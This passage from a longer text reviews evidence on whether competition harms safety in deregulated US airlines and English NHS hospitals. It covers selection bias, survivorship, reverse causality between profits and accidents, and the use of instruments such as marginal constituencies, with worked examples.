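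## Which firms and patients are being compared

If a lottery decided which regions opened to competition, the regions with and without competition would be alike at the start, apart from chance. Governments did not use lotteries to introduce competition among airlines or hospitals. The airlines that started after 1978 were young and mostly small, and patients who can choose a hospital don't choose at random. When two groups have different safety records, some or all of the difference may therefore come from which firms or patients are in each group.

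### New airlines and established ones

Barnett and Higgins blamed new jet airlines for holding back the improvement in American air safety, and Rose gives the figures behind the claim. Between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's risk of death per flight was 1 in 11.8 million on the established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones, nearly 14 times as high. But only three of the 19 had passenger deaths on domestic flights, and each had a single fatal crash. The new airlines' combined rate is high because they carried few passengers.

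Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A 95 per cent interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the new airlines' risk between 1 in 4.2 million and 1 in 300,000. Even the lowest risk in that range is nearly three times the established airlines' risk. The new airlines were therefore probably more dangerous as a group, but this is weak evidence about a typical member. An airline with 100,000 flights and a risk of 1 in 870,000 would have an 89 per cent chance of a clean record, so the 16 airlines without deaths could have been very safe or quite dangerous.

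The answer also depends on which airlines count as new. People Express was founded after deregulation. World Airlines had flown charters before 1978 and was new only to scheduled flights between states. Pacific Southwest had flown within California since 1948. Most studies group all three kinds together.

A tiny airline can dominate the result. World's rate of 51 accidents per million departures, for example, came from two accidents in about 39,000 departures. A group of new airlines with three fatal accidents in 3.3 million departures would have a rate of 0.9 per million. If one of those accidents belonged to an airline of World's size, leaving that airline out would remove about 1 per cent of the departures and a third of the accidents, and the group's rate would fall to 0.6 per million. Rose knew of no study that had tested how much the fatal accident rate depends on which airlines are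 included.

The measure of safety matters even more than the definition.

| Measure | Researchers | New airlines compared with established ones |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death per flight | Barnett and Higgins | Nearly 14 times as high |
| Fatal accidents per departure | Oster and Zorn | About 4 times as high |
| Accidents from pilot error per departure | Oster and Zorn | Nearly 4 times as high |
| All accidents per departure | Kanafani and Keeler | No significant difference |
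| All accidents, after adjustments | Evans | Less than half as high |

Evans's estimate comes from an equation for the logarithm of the accident rate. Relative to established airlines before 1978, the new airlines score about −1.3 and the established airlines after 1978 about −0.5. The new airlines' rate as a share of the established airlines' rate is therefore

e^(−1.3) ÷ e^(−0.5) = e^(−0.8), or about 0.45.

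Rose's estimate is 44 per cent. Evans got much the same result whether he counted only completely new airlines or also included those that had flown charters or within one state. He suggests that regulators watched newly certified airlines more closely. If so, the comparison measures the effects of both extra inspection and being new.

The two sets of results can both be right. Most accidents kill nobody, so a group can have fewer accidents but more fatal ones. Rose's earlier finding that experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents, but hardly fewer accidents in total, fits this pattern. So does Oster and Zorn's finding that pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million departures at the new airlines and 0.16 at the trunk airlines. New airlines may have hired less experienced pilots or trained them less well.

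If inexperience caused the extra deaths, deregulation would still be responsible for them, because it let the new airlines in, but competition need not have made any airline careless. This distinction may not matter much to a government deciding whether to open a market. It matters a lot to anyone who wants to know how competition changes the behaviour of existing firms, because comparing old firms with new ones doesn't measure that.

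### Airlines that went out of business

Most of the 19 new airlines had failed by 1991, when Rose wrote. Failures can distort a safety comparison if careless airlines are more likely to fail.

In a made-up example, ten new airlines each make 100,000 flights a year. Five have 2 accidents per million flights and five have 6, so the group averages 4. Established airlines average 3. After a few years, three of the new airlines with the higher accident rate have failed. The seven survivors average (5 × 2 + 2 × 6) ÷ 7, or about 3.1 accidents per million flights.

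A researcher who looks up the past records of airlines still in business will see only the seven survivors and conclude that new airlines were about as safe as old ones. But in the first year, passengers on the new airlines faced a rate a third higher than on the established airlines. A researcher who includes all ten but looks only at the trend will see the rate fall by about a fifth, although no airline has changed its practices. That fall benefits passengers, and competition may have caused it, but it comes from careless airlines closing and doesn't show that competition makes the remaining ones more careful.

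Airline failures can also hide harm from financial pressure. An airline close to bankruptcy might put off maintenance in its last months, and a study that requires a full year of accounts would leave those months out. But if airlines failed for reasons unrelated to safety, such as setting fares too low or borrowing too much, their departure would cause no bias. Rose doesn't say why the new airlines failed, so we can't tell which applies.

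The established airlines were survivors too. They had decades of experience, and the Civil Aeronautics Board had helped some of them through financial trouble. A fairer comparison would follow every airline from its first flight to its last and compare new airlines with established ones as they were at the same age. That would require records from the 1930s and 1940s, when flying was far more dangerous, so the researcher would have to adjust for half a century of improvements in technology.

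### Patients who choose their hospital

Selection is harder to deal with in hospitals, because a patient's reason for choosing a hospital may also affect whether they survive. Suppose Northgate has the better surgeons, and frail patients are the most willing to travel to reach them. The table shows deaths after a planned operation at Northgate and Hillford.

| Hospital | Ordinary patients | Frail patients | All patients |
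|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 4 of 200 (2%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Hillford | 9 of 300 (3%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 21 of 400 (5.25%) |

Northgate is safer for both kinds of patient, yet its overall death rate is higher. Researchers can correct for this if the hospitals record which patients are frail. Otherwise, Northgate will look worse. A reform that gives patients more choice adds to the problem because it changes which patients go to which hospital at the same time as it changes competition. Fixed effects would not remove a difference in patients that began with the reform.

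In January 2006 the English NHS told family doctors to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of four or five hospitals. From April 2008 patients could choose any qualified hospital, public or private. Because the government now fixed the price of each treatment, hospitals had to compete on quality and waiting times. Managers had some reason to want more patients, because the most successful hospitals could keep their surpluses and the government sometimes replaced managers of hospitals that performed poorly.

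Two teams studied the effect of competition on deaths among emergency heart-attack patients. These patients don't choose their hospital, so the problem in the table hardly arises. Deaths are also common enough to measure. In 2008, 11.7 per cent of emergency heart-attack patients died within 30 days, compared with 0.2 per cent of patients who had a planned hip replacement. Prompt, competent treatment makes a clear difference to survival, and hospitals can't easily manipulate the figures.

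### What the heart-attack studies found

Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, used the records of 433,325 heart-attack patients treated at 227 hospital sites between 2002 and 2008. Around each family doctor's practice they drew a circle wide enough to include 95 per cent of its patients' journeys for planned operations, then calculated how concentrated the hospitals inside it were. Their index is the natural logarithm of the number of equal-sized hospitals that would give the same concentration. It is 0 for one hospital, 0.69 for two of equal size and 1.39 for four.

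Cooper and colleagues then checked whether the death rate fell faster after mid-2006 in areas with a higher index. The rate averaged 13.8 per cent over the period and was falling everywhere. After the reform it fell by an extra 0.14 percentage points a quarter for each point of the index, so moving from two equal hospitals to four was associated with an extra fall of about 0.39 points a year (0.14 × 4 × 0.69). They estimate that the reform saved about 300 lives a year, compared with a hypothetical England in which every area had only one hospital.

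One of several other explanations they tested was that cities had improved faster than the countryside for reasons unrelated to hospital competition. To check this, they replaced hospital concentration with the concentration of local secondary schools, which are also closer together in cities but have nothing to do with heart attacks. The estimated effect was close to zero. An indicator for living in a city gave an effect about half as large as the main one, and it could easily have been due to chance.

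The evidence is weaker when split by year. Deaths fell faster in competitive areas in 2006, 2007 and 2008, but only the 2007 difference was statistically significant. Trends before the reform were similar on the main index, but on three of the alternative measures, deaths had been falling slightly more slowly in competitive areas before 2006. Some of the later improvement on those measures could therefore have been catching up.

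*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals in the financial years 2003 and 2007, calculating market concentration from predictions of where patients would go. Hospitals with more competition had higher death rates before the reform and lower ones afterwards. Patients at hospitals more exposed to competition were less likely to die and had shorter stays, and treating them cost no more. Bevan and Skellern report the team's estimate that the reform saved about 4,800 years of life each year.

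Gaynor and colleagues also found that deaths from all causes fell more at hospitals facing competition, even after excluding deaths from heart attacks. This is useful evidence against Black's objection that a national programme for heart care, introduced in the same decade, explains the improvement. When they adjusted for treatments that the programme promoted, such as clot-dissolving drugs, the estimated benefit of competition grew. According to Bevan and Skellern, this was because the use of these drugs had increased mainly in rural areas, where hospitals had few rivals.

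Hospitals, like airlines, can drop out of a sample. Gaynor and colleagues' study lost some because of reorganisations and gaps in the data, and these tended to be in areas with more competition. The researchers found no link between leaving the sample and the change in the concentration a hospital faced, and concluded that the losses did not bias their estimates. But their method compares hospitals by the level of concentration, which was linked to leaving the sample. The estimates could still be biased if the missing hospitals were improving more slowly than the others, though only a few were missing.

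### Whether heart attacks are a good test

The researchers favoured heart attacks because patients have little choice of hospital, and critics objected for the same reason. Roger Boyle, the government's adviser on heart disease, called it "bizarre to choose a condition where choice by consumer can have virtually no effect". Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener, three health and social policy academics who quoted him on a London School of Economics blog, argued that no biological mechanism could link choosing a hospital for a hip operation to surviving a heart attack. They added that fewer than half of patients remembered being offered a choice, and accused the researchers of data dredging, which means repeating an analysis until a significant result appears.

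In a reply on the same blog, Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues said the mechanism was financial. Hospitals that had to compete for planned surgery would improve their management, and better management would help all their patients. If 49 per cent of patients remembered having a choice, that was enough to put a hospital's income at risk, and the threat of losing patients might be enough on its own. They claimed only that heart-attack deaths fell faster where there was more competition, not that competition caused the general fall.

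Boyle's objection misses the reason for using heart attacks, which is that the patients don't choose their hospital. The accusation of data dredging is also weak, because Cooper and colleagues got the same answer from 13 different measures of competition. But that agreement provides much less reassurance than 13 separate tests would, because the measures are similar. In their reply, Cooper and colleagues describe them as not heavily correlated, yet in their own paper the measures based on a 30-kilometre radius, a 30-minute drive and predicted patient flows have correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with one another.

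The main evidence for the mechanism comes from a study by Nick Bloom, Propper and others, which Bevan and Skellern summarise. It found that an additional rival improved the quality of a hospital's management and reduced heart-attack deaths by 9.5 per cent. The team needed differences in the number of hospitals between areas that were unrelated to the hospitals' quality, so they used the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies they might lose. Bevan and Skellern point out that a hospital safe from closure may also do better because it is more stable.

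Their more serious objection is that heart-attack deaths may not reflect the quality of planned surgery, which is where hospitals compete. The same hospital can have excellent and poor departments. Bevan and Skellern found no significant relation between English hospitals' overall death rates in 2009–10 and patients' reports of how much a hernia or hip operation had helped them. Cooper and colleagues had reported that hospitals with more heart-attack deaths also had more deaths overall and longer waits for hip and knee operations. Both correlations are 0.33, so differences in heart-attack deaths account for about 11 per cent of the variation in each of the other measures (0.33²).

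Bevan and Skellern had thought that managers might neglect emergency care, so they read the two studies as showing that patient choice didn't harm the rest of the hospital. Politicians drew a stronger conclusion. The prime minister, David Cameron, had cited the research by Cooper and colleagues to support his government's plans to extend competition.

Later work weakened the heart-attack result. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) studied 288,279 heart-attack patients aged 35 to 74 between 2002 and 2010, as well as patients with hip fractures or strokes. They separated types of heart attack, whose death rates ranged from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent. They also allowed the effect of each patient trait to change after 2006, because hospitals were moving to payment by type of treatment, which gave them a reason to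 record more of their patients' illnesses. The same patient might then look sicker on paper than before, which would make the hospital seem better at keeping patients alive.

With these adjustments, the reform reduced heart-attack deaths by an estimated 0.18 percentage points at a hospital with the average number of rivals, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 0.91 points to a rise of 0.56. That range includes a worthwhile benefit, so the estimate doesn't contradict the earlier studies. It does show that their result depends on how researchers describe the patients. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 points from an average of 3.5 per cent, which was just statistically significant. The effect on stroke deaths could have been chance.

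### Planned operations

Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, studied patients for whom hospitals were competing, who had hip replacements, knee replacements or heart bypass operations from 2002 to 2010. Few of these patients die, so the study's main measure was whether a patient had to return to hospital as an emergency within 28 days of going home.

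These patients chose their hospitals, so the researchers had to control for illness that the records didn't show. In the first of two steps, they predicted each patient's hospital, mainly from the distances between the patient's home and nearby hospitals. Suppose a patient lives next to Northgate, and the prediction gives a 90 per cent chance of going there and a 5 per cent chance of going to Riverside. If the patient goes to Riverside, the prediction for Riverside is wrong by 95 percentage points. Something the records don't show, perhaps a complicated illness, may have led the patient to travel.

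In the second step, the researchers added these prediction errors to the equation for readmissions. If patients who travel unexpectedly far are sicker than the data show, the errors account for the effect of that hidden illness, and the equation no longer attributes it to the hospital. This works only if distance affects where patients go but does not directly affect their recovery. That is plausible for a hip replacement, because few people would move house to be near a hospital for one operation.

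At a hospital with the average number of rivals, the reform raised emergency readmissions after hip replacements by 0.57 percentage points, from a base of 5.7 per cent, compared with a hospital that had no rivals. For knee replacements the rise was 0.30 points, from a base of under 2 per cent. The reform had no detectable effect on bypass patients. Controlling for hidden illness doubled the estimate for knees and increased it by about a fifth for hips, but also made the hip result less certain. The first-step predictions were made in two ways, and with the simpler method the rise in hip readmissions was no longer statistically significant.

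Supporters of the reform expected the opposite. Moscelli and colleagues suggest that the fixed price was too low. If the operation in the earlier example cost £3,300 instead of £2,500, a hospital paid £3,000 would lose £300 on each extra patient, and one with a good reputation would attract more patients and lose more money once patients could choose freely. Their rough calculations suggest that hospitals lost more on hips and knees than on bypass operations, which would explain why only hip and knee patients did worse. Hospitals with more rivals also increased waiting times relative to the others and sent hip and knee patients home sooner.

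Readmission counts can mislead because patients who die soon after an operation can't be readmitted, so a hospital with more deaths would have fewer patients left to return. Moscelli and colleagues corrected for this among bypass patients, about 1 per cent of whom died, and found no change. They judged deaths after hip and knee replacements too rare to matter.

Private clinics' share of NHS-funded hip replacements rose from 1.3 per cent in 2005–06 to 13.6 per cent in 2010–11. The clinics took many of the healthier patients, which left NHS hospitals with sicker ones. If more clinics opened near hospitals that already had many rivals, those hospitals could look worse without giving worse care. Moscelli and colleagues allowed for the number of private hospitals nearby and for patients' choice between NHS and private care, and their results barely changed.

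Their data also support Bevan and Skellern's main objection. A hospital's death rate for heart attacks or hip fractures was only weakly related to its results for planned operations, and the only statistically significant correlations were negative. The 2020 paper reports that the reform reduced heart-attack deaths, but largely the same team could not confirm this in the 2018 paper. The two papers adjusted for patients' illnesses differently and measured competition in different markets. The direction of the effect on planned hip and knee surgery seems fairly robust within the 2020 paper, but researchers cannot prove that any adjustment captures all the hidden differences between patients.

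### The 2019 dispute over patient harm

The dispute returned in February 2019, when the Competition and Markets Authority, which rules on mergers in Britain, published a working paper on whether hospital competition reduces harm to patients. The authority said the paper provided "further empirical evidence that competition ultimately benefits patients". The Health Foundation's *'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* (2019) concluded that the analysis could not support this claim. It said many similar studies had the same weakness and called for better designs.

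A regulator wants to know what will happen if two particular hospitals merge, but a study of competition may compare hospitals that have always had few rivals with others that have always had many. Hospitals also don't merge at random. If a struggling hospital merges with a successful neighbour, patients at the combined hospital may do badly because of problems that existed before the merger. To measure a merger's effect, a researcher would need to compare the merged hospitals with others that were struggling as much but stayed separate.

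### Data that would settle the English question

Bevan and Skellern argue that researchers need measures specific to planned surgery, such as patients' own reports of pain and mobility before and after an operation. Because each patient provides a starting score, a hospital that attracts frail patients doesn't automatically look worse. But England began collecting these reports only in April 2009, three years after the 2006 reform. Bevan and Skellern suggest comparing England with the other countries of the United Kingdom, which did not introduce the reform. The comparison would be stronger if those countries had collected the same reports from before 2006, but none of the data go back that far.

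Sample size would not be a serious obstacle. Moscelli and colleagues estimated a rise of about a tenth in readmissions after hip replacement. By the same formula as for airline accidents, a difference-in-differences study would need about 3,300 readmissions in each of its four groups to detect a rise of that size. At the readmission rate for hips, that is about 230,000 patients in total, or five years of English hip replacements. The real number would be somewhat higher, because patients at the same hospital share surgeons and managers.

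A future reform could provide better evidence if the government collected patients' reports for a few years beforehand and then introduced choice area by area in random order. Researchers should count everyone who joins a waiting list, including those who go to private clinics or die before the operation, and group them by where they live instead of by the hospital they choose. Selection could not then create a difference between the areas, because choosing a different hospital would not move anyone to another group.

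Researchers would also need to know what each operation costs each hospital. If care got worse only where the fixed price was below the cost, the government could keep patient choice and raise the price. If care got worse even where extra patients were profitable, a low price would not explain the decline, and the case against competition would be much stronger.

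## Whether low profits cause accidents or the reverse

People who fear airline competition often argue that it lowers profits and that airlines short of money skimp on maintenance and training. Several researchers have checked whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. Some found that they do, but that alone doesn't show that low profits cause accidents. Studies of hospital competition have a similar problem, because a hospital's quality affects how much competition it seems to face.

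### Four explanations for one pattern

An airline with low profits might cut its safety spending and then have more accidents. But accidents also reduce profits, because the airline has to replace the aircraft and pay damages, and it can lose passengers. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, cites an estimate that Taiwanese airlines lost about 22 per cent of their monthly traffic for around two and a half months after a crash.

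Profits and accidents could also be linked without either causing the other. A well-managed airline may earn higher profits and have fewer accidents.

Safety spending also complicates the comparison because it reduces profits. An airline with $100 million of revenue and $95 million of operating costs has an operating margin of 5 per cent. Spending another $2 million on maintenance would cut the margin to 3 per cent and, if the maintenance works, reduce accidents. Low profits would then go with better safety, which could hide harm to safety at airlines that were short of money. Over a longer period, safer airlines might instead have higher profits, because a reputation for safety may let them charge higher fares.

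### Two airlines with different managers

Suppose Alder Air has good managers and Birch Air has poor ones. Both airlines earn more when the economy is strong, but each airline's accident risk stays the same. The accident rates are per million flights and are not affected by chance.

| Year | Alder's margin | Alder's accident rate | Birch's margin | Birch's accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2 | 0% | 4 |
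| 2 | 10% | 2 | 4% | 4 |
| 3 | 8% | 2 | 2% | 4 |

Giving Birch more money would not prevent any accidents. Comparing each airline only with itself correctly shows no link between margin and accident rate, because Birch's rate was 4 whether its margin was zero or 4 per cent. But a researcher who fits a straight line through all six observations will find that each extra percentage point of margin is associated with 0.26 fewer accidents per million flights, about 9 per cent of the average rate.

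This second method works only while the managers stay the same. If Birch hires Alder's managers in year 4, its margin might rise to 8 per cent and its accident rate fall to 2. Birch's own record would then show fewer accidents when profits were higher, even though profit still had no effect on safety.

### Rose's study of 35 airlines

Rose's 1990 study of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 is the best-known test of the link. She measured profit by the operating margin, which is the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. Her model was

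expected accidents = departures × e^(B₀ + B₁ × last year's margin + other terms).

The other terms allow for an airline's average flight length, its past experience, the share of its flights that were international and whether it flew in Alaska. They also give each year its own baseline. The Poisson formula gives the chance of each possible number of accidents, and Rose chose the values of B that made the recorded numbers most likely.

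She estimated B₁ at −0.969, so a margin one standard deviation (7.6 points) higher goes with about 7.4 per cent fewer accidents (0.969 × 7.6). At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident every 16 years for an airline with 250,000 departures a year. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 15 per cent fewer accidents to very slightly more, so the result is statistically significant only by a looser standard than usual.

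Rose then divided the airlines by size. The table shows the change in accidents associated with a margin 7.6 points higher, calculated from her coefficients in the same way.

| Departures a year | Airlines | No baseline for each airline | Each airline compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | −17% (could be chance) | −21% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | −6% (could be chance) | −14% |
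| Over 225,000 | 6 | 0% | −5% (could be chance) |

The link between low profits and accidents looks strongest at the small airlines and weak or absent at the largest. But in the model without airline baselines, Rose could not rule out from the accident data that the link was the same for all three groups. The difference was clearer when she used incidents at 26 airlines in 1981–86. A profit margin one percentage point higher went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and slightly more at the largest, although differences in reporting may have distorted these figures.

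Rose suggests that large airlines can borrow more easily when profits are low, or that the FAA watches them more closely. Either would make their safety spending depend less on profits. But the group of small airlines also includes all the Alaskan, Hawaiian and territorial airlines. A postponed repair may be more dangerous in an Alaskan winter, so the difference between large and small airlines might partly reflect where they flew.

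### Last year's profit and each airline's own record

Rose used the previous year's margin because a crash in 1975 cannot have reduced profits in 1974. The delay also allows time for any cuts in maintenance or training to affect safety.

Using last year's margin doesn't remove reverse causality if an airline stays dangerous for several years. Suppose an airline's training gets worse for reasons unrelated to money, and it crashes in both 1974 and 1975. The first crash lowers its 1974 profit, which then seems to predict the second. This problem probably explains little of Rose's result, because an airline with more accidents than expected in one year had only very slightly more than expected the next. She also cites a test by Golbe that found no sign of accidents affecting profits, but Golbe's sample was too small for this to be very reassuring.

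Comparing each airline with itself deals with the problem of Alder and Birch. When Rose gave each airline its own baseline, the estimated effect of profits grew larger and more precise. The link should have disappeared if permanently good managers explained it. Rose considers the result strong evidence against the management explanation and says it supports the view that profits affect safety. It also counts against the idea that the safest airlines simply charge higher fares year after year.

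Any remaining reverse causality probably makes this second estimate too small. Suppose an airline with a constant level of risk has one crash in ten years, in year 4, and the crash lowers its profits in years 4 and 5. Years 5 and 6 then follow years of low profit but have no accidents, compared with the airline's average of 0.1 a year, so low profit would seem to make the airline safer.

Changes within an airline are harder to rule out. An airline that expands quickly may cut fares to fill its new flights and hire inexperienced pilots to fly them, so its profits would fall and its accidents rise without a shortage of money. A merger could disrupt both finances and safety. Eleven of Rose's 35 airlines left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers or takeovers, which means many of them went through this kind of disruption.

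If low profits cause accidents, they should also predict lower spending on safety and worse quality in other respects. Rose recommended testing this but had no adequate data on maintenance, staff or equipment. She also could not tell whether airlines were struggling to borrow, taking risks because they were close to bankruptcy, or spending less on their reputation.

### Later studies of airlines

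*Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) extended the American data. According to Savage, it covered 12 major and 18 regional airlines from 1980 to 2002, and its results were very similar to Rose's. More profitable airlines had fewer accidents overall. The link was weaker but still detectable among the regional airlines, and statistically insignificant among the majors.

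A Canadian study by Dionne and others, which Savage also describes, complicates this picture. It covered 120 airlines from 1976 to 1987. Among the smaller ones, higher margins were associated with more accidents, but those that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents. Maintenance spending lowers the reported margin, so the less profitable airlines may have taken more care.

Dionne's results on debt partly support the idea that firms near bankruptcy take more risks. Airlines that owed more than they owned had worse safety records than solvent airlines. But among small solvent airlines, those with more debt relative to their own capital were safer. Borrowing may have paid for newer aircraft or better equipment, so the amount of debt is a poor measure of financial trouble.

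Peter Madsen's study of American airlines suggests that the relationship between profits and accidents is not a straight line. BYU News reports that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and that the chance of an accident fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent by which profits differed from the target in either direction. Madsen thinks people take risks, perhaps without realising it, when they are close to a goal. If he is right, a researcher who fits a straight line will find that higher profits appear to make airlines more dangerous when most of the sample is below target, and safer when most of it is above.

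Madsen's data included 915 accidents, some as minor as a baggage cart hitting an aircraft, and he found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents. He judged each airline's profits against its own recent performance, so an airline that loses money every year could be on target and still be close to bankruptcy. His finding that airlines far below target were relatively safe therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that desperate airlines cut corners.

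*Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports causality tests in which profits did not cause accidents when the two were tested on their own. It also reports some evidence that profits and growth in the load factor (the share of seats filled) did cause accidents. Such tests usually check whether past profits help to predict accidents after accounting for past accidents. A positive result could therefore arise because a change of management affected profits first and safety later.

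The most recent figures come from *Are Unprofitable Airlines More Likely to Be Unsafe?* (2023), a student project at the University of Essex that applied a version of Rose's model to 40 American airlines from 2010 to 2019. It found no significant link between profit margins and accidents overall. When the student divided the airlines by size, higher margins went with fewer accidents at small and medium airlines and more at large ones, though the results for medium and large airlines were only marginally significant.

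These results deserve little weight. The student didn't compare each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences in management could explain them. The average accident rate in 2010 was 0.092 per thousand departures, almost 30 times the rate in Rose's sample for the early 1980s. A few very small airlines may have raised the average, or the data may contain an error. The student suggests that large airlines became less careful after mergers reduced competition, but did not measure competition.

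### From profits to competition

Even if low profits do cause accidents, a researcher must also know how much competition reduces profits. The effect of competition through this route is

change in margin × effect of margin on accidents.

By Rose's main estimate, an airline whose margin fell by 5 percentage points would have about 5 per cent more accidents. Researchers would need centuries of accident data to detect that change at the large airlines. At small airlines, the estimate that compares each airline with itself over time implies about 14 per cent more accidents for the same fall in margin. By the main estimate, competition would have to cut the average airline's margin by roughly 20 points to raise its accidents by 20 per cent, and that cut is more than two and a half times the margin's standard deviation in Rose's data.

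Rose's study doesn't provide the first number in this calculation, the effect of deregulation on profits. Her baseline for each year removes any fall in profits that affected the whole industry, so her estimate comes from airlines that did better or worse than others in the same year. Anyone using it to judge deregulation would first have to separate deregulation's effect on profits from those of recessions and fuel prices. Competition could also affect safety without changing profits, for instance if passengers found it easier to leave an airline after a crash.

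Rose therefore says that her result "does not argue for or against economic deregulation". She adds that one would also need to know whether regulated airlines had provided too much safety, too little or the right amount. If they had spent more on safety than it was worth to passengers, cheaper fares might justify a small rise in accidents.

Competition has a different effect on profits when the government fixes prices, as it did for English hospitals after 2006. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2011) models a manager who decides how much effort to put into improving a hospital. Suppose each extra patient brings in £500 more than the treatment costs. If the hospital has no rivals, better care might attract 10 more patients, worth £5,000. If it has several rivals, the same improvement might attract 40, worth £20,000, so the manager has more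 reason to make it. If hospitals set their own prices and rivals drove the gain per patient down to £100, those 40 patients would be worth only £4,000. The model predicts that competition increases effort when prices are fixed, but gives no clear prediction when they are not.

### Hospitals that look like monopolists

To test this prediction, a researcher needs a measure of competition that doesn't depend on how good the hospitals are. The concentration index does depend on that if the researcher calculates it from where patients went. In the invented city, Northgate had 50 per cent of the patients, Riverside 30 and St Anne's 20, which gave an index of 3,800. If Northgate hires better surgeons and the shares change to 70, 20 and 10, the index rises to 5,400 although no hospital has closed. A researcher would see better care in a more concentrated market and might conclude that monopoly improves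 care.

The error is reversed if the researcher defines each hospital's market by drawing a circle around its patients, which makes a good hospital seem to face more competition than it does. Kessler and McClellan point out that a bad hospital may attract patients only from nearby, and so seem to have a tiny market with little competition. A regulator who relied on such circles would worry too much about mergers between bad hospitals and too little about mergers between good ones.

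### Predicting where patients will go

In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, Kessler and McClellan (1999) avoid this circularity by calculating concentration from where patients would be expected to go. They studied non-rural heart-attack patients covered by Medicare, the American government's insurance programme for older people, in four of the years from 1985 to 1994.

They first estimated how patients' choices depended on distance, on the patients' age, sex and race, and on whether each hospital was large, public or a teaching hospital. Suppose the model predicts that 70 per cent of patients in a northern district will go to Northgate and 30 per cent to Riverside, while in a southern district 20 per cent will go to Northgate and 80 per cent to Riverside. The index is then 70² + 30² = 5,800 in the north and 20² + 80² = 6,800 in the south.

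Kessler and McClellan then gave each hospital an average of the indices in the districts it served. With 100 patients in each district, Northgate would be expected to draw 70 from the north and 20 from the south, so its index would be (70 × 5,800 + 20 × 6,800) ÷ 90, or about 6,020. Riverside's would be about 6,530. A northern patient has a predicted 70 per cent chance of going to Northgate, so the patient's index is 0.7 × 6,020 + 0.3 × 6,530, or about 6,170. If Northgate hires better surgeons, these figures barely change, because the model does not include quality of care.

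Assigning the index by where patients live also helps, because sicker patients may travel to particular hospitals. Kessler and McClellan compared each postal area with itself over time, so their results depend mainly on changes such as hospitals opening, closing and merging.

From 1991 onwards, patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive quarter, a difference of about 4.4 per cent of the average death rate. Their hospital care also cost about 8 per cent more. When Kessler and McClellan repeated the analysis using the usual circles to define hospital markets, competition still seemed to reduce deaths but now seemed to raise costs. They suggest that expensive, high-quality hospitals attracted patients from far away and so appeared to face more competition.

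The method assumes that distance affects which hospital patients use but is otherwise unrelated to their health or to the quality of care. Living far from any hospital could itself be dangerous during a heart attack, so Kessler and McClellan adjusted for the distance to the nearest one. They also adjusted for the number of hospital beds per patient. But comparing each area with itself over time doesn't account for residents becoming poorer or sicker in the same years as their hospitals closed.

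Bad hospitals may also be more likely to close, which would leave survivors that are better on average and face fewer rivals. That would make competition look harmful, so this bias would shrink the benefit Kessler and McClellan found. But if hospitals closed mostly in declining areas where people's health was getting worse, competition would look more beneficial than it was.

The predictions are also still partly circular. The model classes hospitals with more than 300 beds as large, so a hospital that expands from 280 beds to 320 because patients like it will change category, and its predicted share of patients may rise. This is probably a small problem, since most improvements in care don't change a hospital's category.

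### Hospitals in marginal seats

Bloom and colleagues instead looked for what economists call an instrument, here something that changes the number of hospitals for reasons unrelated to their quality. They used the government's reluctance to close hospitals in seats it might lose. In 2001 a minister lost his seat to a doctor who had campaigned to save Kidderminster Hospital.

The Labour Party was in government during the period Bloom and colleagues studied. Constituencies it had won by less than 5 percentage points had about 10 per cent more hospitals per person than those where any party had a larger majority. The researchers used the share of these marginal seats in the areas around a hospital's rivals to predict how many rivals it would have.

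Interviewers measured management by questioning 161 doctors, nurses and managers at 100 hospital trusts. They scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 18 questions, including how the hospital set targets and promoted staff. The interviewees didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about the hospital's performance in advance. One additional rival raised the management score by 0.4 standard deviations.

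Suppose a study uses political marginality as an instrument for the number of rivals a hospital has. Hospitals in marginal areas have on average 0.5 more rivals than others, and their management scores are 0.2 standard deviations higher. If the extra rivals are the only reason for the higher scores, each one raises scores by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations. But if politicians also put pressure on managers in marginal areas, and this alone raises scores by 0.1, the effect of each rival is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, half the original estimate. When the instrument changes the number of rivals only slightly, even a small direct effect of politics can produce a large error.

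Bloom and colleagues checked for such direct effects. To see whether marginal areas receive more money, they looked for a link between marginality and a hospital's finances and found none, and the NHS allocates funds by a formula based on population and need. To test for political pressure, they adjusted for whether the hospital itself was in a marginal area, and their results held. They could do this because the instrument is based on the areas around a hospital's rivals, which overlap only partly with the hospital's own area.

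They also looked at state secondary schools, which local authorities rather than ministers open and close. Marginal areas had no more schools than other areas, and their schools had no more money and did no better in tests. This suggests that marginal areas are not simply better at running public services. The comparison is weaker evidence about political pressure, because ministers had much more power over hospitals than over schools and could punish the managers of poorly performing hospitals.

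Adjusting for a hospital's own marginality also partly addresses Bevan and Skellern's suggestion that hospitals safe from closure do better because they are more stable. But a hospital may also benefit when its neighbours stay open. If a nearby hospital closes, the remaining one may have to absorb its patients at short notice, which could worsen both management and care even if competition had no effect.

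It is also unclear how rivals would have improved management. Bevan and Skellern note that the data come from 2005–06, before patients had a formal right to choose, although family doctors could already refer patients to different hospitals. Bloom and colleagues suggest that having more hospitals nearby may also have helped the government see which managers were doing badly. In that case, hospitals could have improved without any patients going elsewhere, and giving patients more choice might not have helped.

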